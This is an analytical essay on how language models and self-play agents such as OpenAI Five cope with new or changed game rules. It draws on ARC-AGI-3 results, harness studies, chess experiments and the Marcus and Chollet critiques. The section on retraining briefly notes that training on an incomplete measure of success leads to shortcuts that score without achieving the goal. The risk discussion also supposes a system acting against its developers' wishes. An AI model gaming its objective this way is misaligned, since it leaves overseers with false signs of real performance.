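A person can describe almost any rule change to a large language model in a sentence or two, including changes the model's designers never foresaw. This is possible because the model takes text as input and has learned first from huge collections of text and then from many kinds of task. If nobody supplies the rules, the model may still infer them from what happens as it plays.

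The policy of such a model has the form

π(*a* | *o*, *r*, *h*)

The description of the rules, *r*, may now be empty. The new term, *h*, is the history of the session: earlier observations, the model's past actions, and any reasoning or notes it wrote. The weights stay fixed during the session, while *h* grows with every move. If stepping on a blue square opened a door ten moves ago, that event is in the history and can influence the next action. Researchers call this in-context learning. It is fast, but it doesn't carry over to a new session, which starts with an empty history and the same weights.

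OpenAI Five also had a memory, but it played only Dota 2, so its training rarely rewarded using that memory to work out unfamiliar rules.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched a test of how well models play games whose rules they have not met. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 small video games, of which 25 are public. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 of the hidden games and keeps the other 55 for a competition.

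The player sees a grid of 64×64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo the last action or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns. A model's only instructions are that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply. It has to find out what each key does, which objects matter and what counts as winning. The first level of each game introduces the basic mechanics, and later levels combine them in harder puzzles. The public set has 183 levels, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper about one system for playing these games.

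The designers used no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and tried to avoid resemblance to existing games. They also compared the games with each other, and considered two too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. To rule out lucky wins, they ran random players for up to a million steps and required that they beat no level after the first.

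### Scoring by the number of actions

Completing a level is not enough for a good score. The model also has to do it in few actions:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

The paper's text caps a level's score at 115%, but its formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%. A model that needs 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths, so a model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

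The score counts only the actions a model takes in the game. It excludes computation and anything the model learned before the game began, so it measures how much experience of a new game the model needs, not the total experience behind its skill.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this threshold, so it does not mean that a typical person can. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, so people who got stuck do not affect it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

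### From under 1% to 100%

The foundation tested four models on the hidden games at launch. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. A model that completed only the first level of every game at the human pace would have scored several percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, so neither of these later releases beat Opus 4.6.

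Part of the difficulty may have come from the grids. *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of text games, rebuilt five of the public games with short strings of text in place of pictures. People needed fewer steps than the models in the original games, but not in the text versions. The copies are inexact because some of the puzzles are spatial, and the switch to text could have made the games harder for people as well as easier for models.

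Scores then rose quickly. The table shows scores on the hidden games that the foundation reserves for commercial models. A "harness" is the software that connects a model to a game, and the standard one gives every model the same minimal interface. The right-hand column comes from the launch paper and ARC Prize's *Results* page. For the two November models, the scores with the standard harness come from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter posts *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (both 2026), with the second post quoting ARC Prize.

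| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Highest official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Each row is a different model with newly trained weights. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents its successor as a new frontier model. The rise from 0.5% to 100% therefore measures eight months of progress in training models rather than one fixed model's adaptation to new games. The model in each row adapts during a game, which the early models could barely do.

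Not every recent language model has this ability. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, solves 81.7% of the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, but scores 2.55% on the interactive games. Meta's Muse Spark Open, released in October, scores 0.42% on the games.

### What a fixed model gains from its history

The difference between the two columns comes from what the model retains. With the standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it writes. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% came from a "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also needed a provider adapter.

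OpenAI had tested the effect of memory in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model had a record of its moves but not of its reasoning, so it had to interpret the game again on each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

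The weights and the games were the same in both runs, so this is good evidence that the model's adaptation depends on its history. Lost information may not fully explain the difference, though. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes it also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the same gap for GPT-6 Astra. Its headline overstates the harness's role. Both the training and the memory mattered, since the new model also scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on the standard harness.

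ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model kept notes on objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans, in a compact shorthand that it made up for each game. In a separate test, where it could also run code, it wrote a route-finder for a maze game, then added programs for combat and for moving patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. Peng and colleagues' Monopoly program also kept an explicit record of the rules outside its network, but its designers had decided in advance what the record could contain, whereas Astra had to decide that for itself.

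With the provider adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It still scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none". The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or roughly $340 a game, while human testers received about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. Marcus (2026), in the sceptical commentary *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive but says nobody yet knows how robust its rule-building is.

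### Help from the harness

A harness can also give a model a method for learning a game. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. With no change to its weights, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.33% on the standard harness. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored about 99%.

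These figures somewhat overstate performance. Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result. The public games are also easier than the hidden ones, so a method that works on them may not work on the hidden games. ARC Prize reports that one prize-winner in its 2026 competition found that scores on the public games did not reliably predict scores on the hidden ones.

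The foundation found an extreme example of this before launch. It hired researchers to build harnesses while they could see only three of the games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The first result shows that difficulty reading the grid had not held the model back in that game. The second suggests that the harness supplied a strategy suited to some games, not a general ability to learn them.

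### Had the models trained on similar games?

Because the games are hidden, a model is unlikely to have memorised solutions, but companies could still train on large numbers of invented games in the same style. *ARC-AGI-3* warns about this and describes how it could work for the earlier puzzles in the series. A model would generate new tasks, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, possibly millions of times.

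Some evidence suggests that data from those earlier puzzles reached at least one model. The puzzles represent colours by numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt gave only the numbers and did not name the benchmark. The model's reasoning nevertheless matched green and magenta to the right numbers. This shows that the model had been exposed to the format, but not that Google deliberately trained on it.

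It is unclear whether the high scores on ARC-AGI-3 itself come from a general improvement in reasoning or from companies preparing for a well-known test. OpenAI's description of how it trained GPT-6 Astra is too general to settle the question. The foundation deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones, which should reduce the benefit of copying the public style, but it acknowledges a small risk that the games leak when it sends them to companies' servers. Google's and Anthropic's models passed 97% within about ten weeks of Astra, which is consistent with either explanation.

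Preparation of this kind can work. According to Faisal, the team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition on 4 December with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline. That system, built for these games, scored higher than GPT-6 Astra did on the standard harness, although the two faced different hidden games. Even a specially prepared model has to infer the rules of each new game, so its score would still reflect learning within a session. The skill might extend only to games of the same general kind, much as KataGo handles komi values between those it trained on.

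### Self-play on invented games

*GameSmith* (October 2026) shows that developers can now produce practice games cheaply. A language model writes the rules of a new two-player game, and the same model, in a second role, programs it within a fixed template. A model from another family then programs the game again from the written rules alone. If the two versions ever produce different winners, the researchers reject the game. Together with three existing games, this gave 29 families and 336 variants. Of these variants, 86 change a rule, 77 change the size, and 173 change only how the text presents the game. The median rule change alters the winner or the result in 63% of otherwise identical games.

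The researchers first trained small language models to imitate a larger one playing these games, a step called distillation, and then improved them by self-play. For comparison, they trained other copies in the same two stages on only the three existing games: tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. They mainly wanted to improve general reasoning, but they also tested both groups on 54 variants that neither had trained on. The opponent was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of the same size. The table gives the share of best-of-three series won.

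| Training games | After distillation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Three existing games | 26.7% | 33.5% |
| Many invented games | 39.7% | 42.5% |

When the two finished models played each other, the more widely trained one won 62.7% of the series. But it already led by 13 percentage points before self-play, which reduced the lead to 9. Most of its advantage therefore came from imitating a stronger model on more kinds of game. On the negotiation games, the narrowly trained model finished slightly ahead.

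Some of the difference comes more from rule-following than from strategy. The model trained on three games lost a quarter of its board games by playing on an occupied cell or by running out of space for its answer. The 54 variants were a fairly easy test for the other model, because they all belonged to game families it had trained on and a third of them changed only the presentation. It still lost most of its series to a general-purpose model that had never trained on this collection.

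Variety did help keep self-play useful by limiting draws. Frequent draws, like the ties in Diagonal Hex, leave less to learn from self-play. By the end of training, the share of draws had risen to between 25% and 31% on the three fixed games, as both sides learned to avoid losing, but was between 5% and 15% on the invented games.

### How brittle chess-trained language models are

Training a language model on one game can make it narrow, as other specialised training can. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) examined language models that other researchers had trained on chess and credited with some understanding of the game. For comparison, Tang built KinGPT, a deliberately limited model with 25 million weights, trained only on chess positions paired with their best moves. The test used 600 positions from 300 puzzles with a forced checkmate in one to three moves.

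| Player | Best move found | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 18 | All | 100% |
| KinGPT, puzzles and engine games | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| Stockfish 18, weakest setting | 79.3% | 100% |
| ChessGPT-Base, 3 billion weights | 27.9% | 83.7% |
| KinGPT, engine games only | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| RedPajama, 3 billion weights, no special chess training | 1.2% | 19.3% |

KinGPT also beat C1-4B, a chess-trained model with 4 billion weights, by 70.3% to 53.6% across 20 types of puzzle, though the two were tested on different samples. Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the larger models' scores. The experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that high puzzle scores are poor evidence of understanding, since a model that can do nothing but puzzles also gets them. It does not show how the other models reach their scores.

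The results also depended heavily on details unrelated to the rules. Adding a sentence to the prompt about how many moves remained until checkmate raised one untrained model's share of legal moves from 5.5% to 20%, but lowered RedPajama's from 19.3% to 3.1%. The version of KinGPT trained only on positions from engine games usually failed to make a legal move in puzzles, although the rules are the same. It was trained on about 240 times fewer positions, so the kind of position does not fully explain these failures.

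Tang tested only ordinary chess, so the chess transformer that lost strength in Chess960 and Horde is more direct evidence about changed rules. But Tang's study includes a remedy that would suit a rule change, a checking program that rejected RedPajama's bad moves, listed the legal ones and allowed up to ten attempts. With this feedback, 95.3% of the model's moves were legal and it found the best move 21.2% of the time, compared with 50.8% and 2.0% for ten attempts without feedback. After a rule change, a developer could update the checker without changing the model. However, the study used Stockfish to determine which moves were good, so someone would first need an engine that plays the new game well.

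### Language models against specialists

In these tests, specialist chess programs are far ahead of language models. Stockfish found the right move in every position, even with only a twentieth of a second to think. ChessLLM, a language model that can play complete games, performed at a rating of about 1530 by Tang's calculation, playing against the three weakest levels of Stockfish with up to ten attempts at each move.

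These chess models are much smaller than GPT-6.2 Astra, so they are a poor guide to how it would play. ARC-AGI-3 is also a poor guide, because its games have no trained opponent. As ARC Prize points out, they also have fixed, predictable mechanics and clear goals. A player can solve them by finding the rules and planning a few dozen moves ahead, whereas the strength of AlphaZero or OpenAI Five lay in judging positions too complicated to calculate fully.

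The specialists have the opposite weakness. AlphaZero could not begin an ARC-AGI-3 game without new inputs, new outputs and fresh training. The winner of a 2025 preview competition took an approach closer to AlphaZero's, with a small convolutional network that used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, mostly by trying a large number of actions. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ends. It had been trained on a great deal of other material but needed no further training to play the new game.

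## What the cost of retraining shows about flexible competence

OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of simulated Dota 2 before it beat the world champions, averaging 250 years per day of training, according to OpenAI. At that rate, it played some 2,000 years in the eight days between the switch to version 7.21d and the match with OG. A professional who practised twelve hours a day for the three weeks or so after Valve released that version would have played about 250 hours, roughly a 70,000th as much. Nobody measured how much of the 2,000 years the agent needed, but gaps of this size are the starting point for a long-running argument about what kind of skill it has.

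### The sceptics' argument

The psychologist Gary Marcus made a version of the argument soon after AlphaZero appeared. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats the cognition of any agent as a function of four things:

cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate ways of representing information, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. DeepMind had presented AlphaGo Zero as starting from a blank slate, which would put the first three close to zero. Marcus objects that its programmers had supplied the tree search, the rules, the layout of the board, and network layers that recognise a pattern wherever it occurs. They had also supplied a method for exploiting the symmetry of a Go board, which they left out for chess because chess lacks that symmetry. (Marcus calls AlphaGo and its two successors "AlphaStar",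 a name DeepMind later gave to its StarCraft agent.)

Marcus thinks these parts limit each program to one form of one game. A Go program might need retraining from scratch to play on a board of another size or shape, or to play a game where the aim is to lose, while a person could attempt either straight away.

Later experiments support half of this. The Hex networks failed at Misère Hex, which reverses the aim of the game, but fine-tuning could fix this. A single KataGo network plays on many board sizes. Developers therefore don't have to restart training from random weights when the aim or the board size changes.

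Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, had already made the point about aims using the Atari game Frostbite. The player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo before time runs out. DQN, a DeepMind program that learned Atari games from the screen and the score, trained on 924 hours of Frostbite. It reached less than 10% of the score of a professional games tester who had practised for about two hours. Improved versions later reached 83% and 96%, but the 83% version was still below 3.5% after its first two hours of play. Two of the paper's authors matched the tester after watching two minutes of video and practising for at most twenty minutes.

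They then imagine giving the player a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, narrowly beating a friend, or touching every ice floe exactly once. A person already knows how the floes and hazards behave and can use that to plan for the new goal. DQN learned which actions lead to a high score and has no separate model of the game to plan with. AlphaZero falls between the two, because a programmer can update its simulator but its value estimate still reflects the old goal.

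Lake and colleagues conjecture that a competent player would need little or no further learning. They did not test this, and some of the goals they propose look much harder than others. Anyone can lose on purpose, but finishing every level at the last possible moment would presumably take practice.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives the argument its most general form. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used some general ability to learn it. Chess skill is therefore good evidence of intelligence in a person. A program can get there by other routes, because its developers can build in knowledge of the game or generate more training data. Chollet calls this "buying" skill. Intelligence, on this account, is the efficiency with which a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skills. Without its averages and weightings,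 Chollet's definition has roughly this form:

intelligence ∝ skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the knowledge built into the system, and generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has practised. If two players start with the same priors and reach the same skill at the same task, the one that needed more experience scores lower.

To show how far data alone can go, Chollet describes a lookup table that stores a good action for every situation in its data and treats a new situation like the nearest stored one. With unlimited data, the table could play any video game well while hardly generalising at all. Chollet thought the deep networks of 2019 were conceptually similar, but they generalise better than this comparison suggests. AlphaZero plays well in positions that were not in its training, and OpenAI's small-scale agents could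 handle 80 heroes after training on very few of the possible match-ups. Chollet's argument still holds if such generalisation is broad within the training game but fails in games that differ more than slightly from it. The chess transformer's results in Chess960 and Horde roughly fit this pattern.

The definition has critics. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's work, one speaker doubts that intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts efficient learning as a sign of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the definition may become tied to one class of abstract puzzle, so that tests based on it measure aptitude for those puzzles. Neither objection changes the practical issue, because adapting an agent can take a lot of retraining whether or not adaptability is the right meaning of "intelligence".

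### Chollet's case against OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five is one of Chollet's main examples of skill that comes from large amounts of training, and he gives the same figure as OpenAI, 45,000 years of play. He notes that the agent could play only a restricted version of Dota 2, with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. The correct number is 17, according to OpenAI, but the error doesn't affect his argument.

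The other charge is that the agent was brittle. Chollet writes that players well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably within days of its public release. OpenAI had opened it to everyone from 18 to 21 April 2019, partly to learn whether such strategies existed. Berner and colleagues report that it won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games and that 29 teams beat it 42 times. Both accounts can be true, since a few teams may have found a dependable method while thousands of others found none, but "very brittle" is a strong description of that record.

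Those teams beat the agent under the rules it had trained on, so their wins are evidence of weakness against unfamiliar strategies, not under unfamiliar rules. OpenAI's decision to drop the hero Lich after a patch would have been better evidence for Chollet's argument.

However, the agent could play alongside people without special training, which suggests some flexibility. It had only ever trained with copies of itself controlling the other heroes on its team, and OpenAI had assumed it would need extra training to play with humans. Human testers described their artificial teammates as supportive, and the professional commentator Sheever recalled one giving up its life for her hero. The agent generalised beyond its training, but only modestly, since the game and the goal were the same.

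### From costly retraining to reassurance about AI

Marcus, Lake and colleagues, and Chollet were writing about how to build and measure intelligence. Danger was not their subject. But their argument lends itself to a reassuring inference about AI risk, which runs as follows:

1. An agent trained by self-play needs vast experience to become skilled, and vast new experience whenever the game changes.
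2. The real world keeps changing, often without notice.
3. Such an agent would therefore keep failing outside the conditions of its training.
4. A system that keeps failing in this way cannot do serious harm on its own.

The claim about experience is much better supported for learning a game than for adjusting to a change in it. Nobody disputes the 45,000 years of training. The 2,000 years on version 7.21d are only how long OpenAI trained the agent, not how long it needed to adjust. It might have regained its earlier strength after a tenth of that time, or it might still have been weaker than before when it won.

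Whether a changing world defeats an agent depends on how fast the changes come compared with retraining. If retraining takes *r* days and a change arrives every *c* days, the share of the time for which the agent is up to date is

1 − *r*/*c*

Dota 2's version 7.20 came out sixteen weeks after 7.19, and 7.21 came out ten weeks after that. An agent that needed Rerun's 55 days to retrain would have been up to date for 51% of the longer gap and 21% of the shorter one. If eight days of continued training were enough, the figures would be 93% and 89%. Chess rules change over centuries, and AlphaZero could have learned each of its nine variants in less than a day.

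The formula also underrates outdated agents by treating them as useless. An early AlphaStar snapshot that had learned only from older versions of StarCraft II still ranked above 84% of human players on a newer one. Much of the world, including the laws of physics and most of any language, also stays the same from one month to the next. An agent would keep failing only if the changes affected the things its skill depended on.

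### Three kinds of flexibility

The inference also treats "the agent" as one thing, when there are three candidates for what adapts to a new rule.

| What adapts | What it can change | Evidence from games |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | Only its record of the current session, if it keeps one | A chess transformer lost over 200 rating points in Chess960, while recent language models work out unfamiliar puzzle games |
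| The learning algorithm | The weights | AlphaZero's algorithm learned nine chess variants with the same settings |
| Developers with computing power | Anything, including the inputs, the rewards and the code | OpenAI kept one agent in training through three Dota 2 patches |

Chollet draws a related distinction between "system-centric" generalisation, which is handling situations the system has not met before, and the stricter "developer-aware" generalisation, which is handling situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before. Chollet notes that the two are equivalent if the developers are counted as part of the system.

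Much of the disagreement over OpenAI Five is about whether to count the people who maintained the network as part of the system. The network could not accept the new inputs that came with a patch by itself. It got through three patches in under a year with OpenAI's staff editing the weights, correcting the rewards and deciding which heroes to leave out. Lake and colleagues make the same point about AlphaGo, which would need reprogramming and retraining for many variants of Go, "directed by the smart humans who programmed AlphaGo".

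For AI risk, whether to count people's ability to retrain a system as part of its flexibility depends on the danger. If the worry is that a system will act against its developers' wishes, only the flexibility it has without them counts, because they will not be there to edit its network. If the worry is what a company or a government could do with a system, their ability to retrain it counts in full. High retraining costs are therefore some reassurance about the first danger, but for the second they show only that the user needs money.

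### Replies to the sceptics

One reply is that nobody should have expected these agents to be flexible. OpenAI Five trained on one version of one game at a time, and learning new rules quickly would not have helped it win. Its rigidity may therefore come from its training task, and the same methods might produce a more adaptable agent if the task rewarded adapting. This seems right, but it weakens the case that beating OG was progress towards general intelligence. If the training never rewarded generality, winning is no evidence of generality. Chollet writes that general abilities make it possible to solve chess, but "there is no clear path from the specific to the general".

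Another reply is that continued training preserved most of the old skill, so the experience behind it was not wasted. The win over OG after eight days on a new version fits this, as do the results from most of the fine-tuned board-game networks. This evidence is weaker than it looks because OpenAI published no before-and-after ratings, some board-game networks showed negative transfer, and Rerun overtook OpenAI Five. The reply probably holds for small changes, but it is unclear how small they have to be.

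The reply with the most new evidence is that broader training produces broader competence. Lake and colleagues discussed the hope that bigger datasets, richer tasks and more computing power might be enough to give networks a human-like starting point. They thought this hope deserved exploring but were "not sure it is a realistic one". Ten years later, language models' scores on hidden games without instructions have risen from under 1% to 100%. This is strong evidence against that doubt, at least for games with fixed mechanics and no opponent.

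Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, tested whether such models also improve with practice at games that do have an opponent. They kept the weights frozen. After each round, the model reviewed its games and revised a store of notes, strategies and small programs. Each game in the next round began with an empty history and access to the store. The researchers measured progress in separate games that the model never reviewed.

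Claude Fable 5's score against a version of Stockfish with limited search rose from 37.5% of the points to an average of 73.3% over the last five of 21 measurements. It had at most 320 practice games to learn from. In Go on a 5×5 board, its score rose from 20% to 80%, and against stronger Go opponents from 0% to 50%. AlphaZero played 44 million games to learn chess, but it started from random weights, whereas Fable 5's training data included text about chess.

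Singh and colleagues also measured efficiency in a way close to Chollet's idea:

agent plasticity = (later score − first score) / cost of learning

Plasticity in this sense has little to do with the loss of plasticity in a network's weights. Across chess, Go and Hex combined, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 percentage points per $1,000 before its improvement levelled off. Fable 5 gained only 57 but ended up the stronger player. A more skilled player can therefore be a less efficient learner, as Chollet predicted.

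Learning efficiently in one game did not guarantee doing so in another, either. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score in the dungeon game NetHack fell from about 570 to 420 with practice. Claude Opus 4.8 got better at Hex but worse at Go. Models that improved little had often saved a relevant note or program and then failed to use it. All four games had their usual rules or a smaller board, so the experiment measures learning from experience but doesn't show how the models would cope with a changed rule. The models also write their own tools, taking over part of the developers' job.

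The last reply is that even if everything said about flexibility is right, safety does not follow. A program may not need to adapt easily to do harm. One that was good at finding flaws in one widely used piece of software could do its damage before anyone changed the software, even if it was helpless afterwards. Also, every human player has to learn a patch individually, while a company can retrain a network once and run as many copies as its computers allow. Retraining that takes far more resources than one person's three weeks of practice may still take fewer than the combined practice of a million people.

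A system that keeps failing may therefore still be able to do serious harm. This doesn't show that game-playing agents are dangerous, and an agent that can only play Dota 2 plainly isn't. Whether a rigid system can do harm depends on what it is good at and who is running it, and we can't learn either from the cost of retraining.

### What retraining needs

Sceptics reply to most of this that retraining by self-play is possible only in special conditions. To retrain OpenAI Five, its developers needed a fast simulator, a clear winner and the new rules as working code. Valve provided all three with every patch, but hardly anyone provides them for other kinds of work.

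Training takes so much experience that the speed of collecting it matters. OpenAI concedes that these quantities "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment". Its parallel simulators together generated Dota 2 play at about 91,000 times real-time speed. A thousand physical robots running continuously would need 45 years to collect 45,000 years of experience, and two years to collect even the 2,000 years' worth used after the last patch.

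Self-play needs a clear winner because the whole training loop depends on the result at the end of the game. A teacher's or manager's work has no such result, or has several that conflict. Chollet argues that nobody can fully define success in advance for a system that will face situations its designers could not foresee, as in most uses of robots. Training on an incomplete measure of success encourages shortcuts that score well without achieving the intended goal.

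The need for code is the least obvious of the three conditions and maybe the most limiting. To ban castling, a programmer changes a line in the simulator, and the agent learns the consequences through self-play. When a rival firm cuts its prices or a court reinterprets a law, somebody has to find out how customers or other courts will react before anyone can simulate the change, and that is most of the problem. Even for the card game Balatro, hobbyists' simulators fell behind the real rules.

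There are partial exceptions. OpenAI trained a controller entirely in simulation to turn a block with a robot hand, then ran it on a physical hand. Programming and mathematics resemble games in that a computer can score millions of attempts, by running tests on code or checking formal proofs. A language model that learns within a session needs no simulator at that stage, because it learns from the real task in a few dozen steps. But developers still need varied tasks, and some way to score them, for the model's original training.

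So the need for a simulator seriously limits self-play but limits AI in general less. It would support the reassuring inference if self-play from random weights were the only way to build a capable agent, as it nearly was for Dota 2 in 2019.

### How people cope with changed rules

The comparison has so far been too generous to people, because it sets a measured drop in agents' performance against an assumed human ability. In 2021 the former world champions Viswanathan Anand and Vladimir Kramnik played a match of no-castling chess in Dortmund. Neither needed millions of practice games first. But Kramnik had already studied the variant with Tomašev and colleagues, and a match between two people can't show how much weaker each was at it than at ordinary chess.

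Psychologists have found such losses in people. *Inflexibility of Experts*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, describes an experiment by Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg in which experts and novices played bridge against a computer under altered rules. Changes to the deeper structure of the game gave the experts more trouble than the novices, who struggled more with changes of appearance. This is probably because the experts' usual procedures had become automatic and were hard to suppress, an explanation similar to the one for negative transfer in networks. The experts still outplayed the novices under the new rules.

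Bilalić and colleagues doubt that this makes experts inflexible. They argue that changing the rules of bridge creates a new game, at which a bridge expert is not an expert. The objection is fair, but anyone who accepts it should also accept that playing Chess960 badly doesn't make a chess network inflexible.

Their own experiments kept the rules fixed. They gave chess players problems with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. The familiar solution distracted experts from the better one so much that they performed about as well as players three standard deviations weaker. The strongest players were the least affected. They also describe an earlier experiment by Pertti Saariluoma, in which only 11% of the solutions players chose were the best available. When Saariluoma moved one piece so that the familiar idea no longer worked, 69% of players in a matched group found the best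 solution. Each group had six players, so the exact figures mean little, but the difference is large.

Human chess skill also depends partly on familiar openings. According to *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, players who specialised in an opening performed about one standard deviation of skill better in positions from it than in positions from other openings, even though the rules were the same. A grandmaster would play only at the level of a master away from familiar openings. A standard deviation in chess is conventionally about 200 Elo points, close to the 224 to 253 points that the chess transformer lost in Chess960. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the human figure comes from memory and problem-solving tests and the transformer's comes from whole games.

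Human experts and game agents may differ mainly in what they can do when their expertise no longer fully applies. *No level up!* reviews studies of specialists in medicine, political science and other fields who worked on problems outside their speciality. They lost some of their expertise and fell back on general problem-solving methods. A frozen network trained on a single game has nothing comparable to fall back on, unless its designers gave it a search algorithm.

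Patches to popular video games should provide better data, since each one affects millions of players. *Heterogeneous Effects of Software Patches in a Multiplayer Online Battle Arena Game* (He, Tran and colleagues, 2021) analysed 62 patches to League of Legends, a game much like Dota 2, using 437,000 matches from 2014 to 2016. Two patches raised the average player's kills by 0.4 to 0.5 per match, and the others had far smaller effects.

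This does not mean that people adapted easily. Every kill is another player's death, so a patch can raise the average without anyone playing better or worse. Win rates don't measure adaptation either, because they average 50% however badly everyone is coping. The transformer's Lichess rating in Chess960 had the same problem. He and colleagues also conclude that patches widened the gap between strong and weak players, but the supporting results fall just short of statistical significance. Their one clearly significant finding is that, after a patch, people who had taken a break between matches did better than people who had not.

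Professional players have a further problem because they specialise in particular characters. A human team can lose its best characters to a patch, much as OpenAI Five lost Lich. *When the Rule-Maker Runs the World Championship* (2026), a study of late patches to League of Legends, points out that the publisher chooses which characters to change based on how often they appear and how well they do overall, not on which teams relied on them to qualify for the championship.

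People also bring much other learning to a game. When critics raised this point, Lake and colleagues agreed and made it part of their case, writing that "People never start completely from scratch" and that a machine meant to learn like a person should not have to either. On that view, a human player should be compared with a system that has broad earlier training, such as a language model, rather than with AlphaZero. Lake and colleagues estimate that the Go champion Lee Sedol had played around 50,000 games in his life, while AlphaGo learned from 100 million or more. That ratio of 2,000 leaves out everything Lee had learned away from the board. It also compares the experience that made each of them strong, not what either would need after a change of rules.

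### Where the two sides expect different results

Sceptics and their critics both accept that the game agents needed an enormous amount of experience, that their frozen networks lost skill when the rules changed, and that developers could usually restore it. They disagree about results that nobody has obtained yet.

| Observation | What the sceptical argument predicts | What the replies predict |
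|---|---|---|
| Experience a strong self-play agent needs to regain its level after a patch | A large share of what it first needed | A small share, unless the patch changes what local patterns mean |
| A language model's play in a deep strategic game with a new rule | It follows the rule but judges positions by the old one | It comes close to a specialist within a few hundred games |
| Training on more kinds of game, then testing on a kind left out | Gains stop near the kinds in training | Gains continue as variety grows |
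| A practical task that changes with no announcement, simulator or score | The agent fails until developers step in | The agent notices the change and adjusts |

Most of what researchers need to test a language model in a strategic game already exists. They could repeat Singh and colleagues' experiment with sideways pawn moves or a ban on castling, against a fixed engine that already plays the variant well. Human players of known strength could play the same engine for the same number of games. Because the engine would not adapt, the results would show how much strength people and models each lose when the rule changes, and how many games each needs to regain it.
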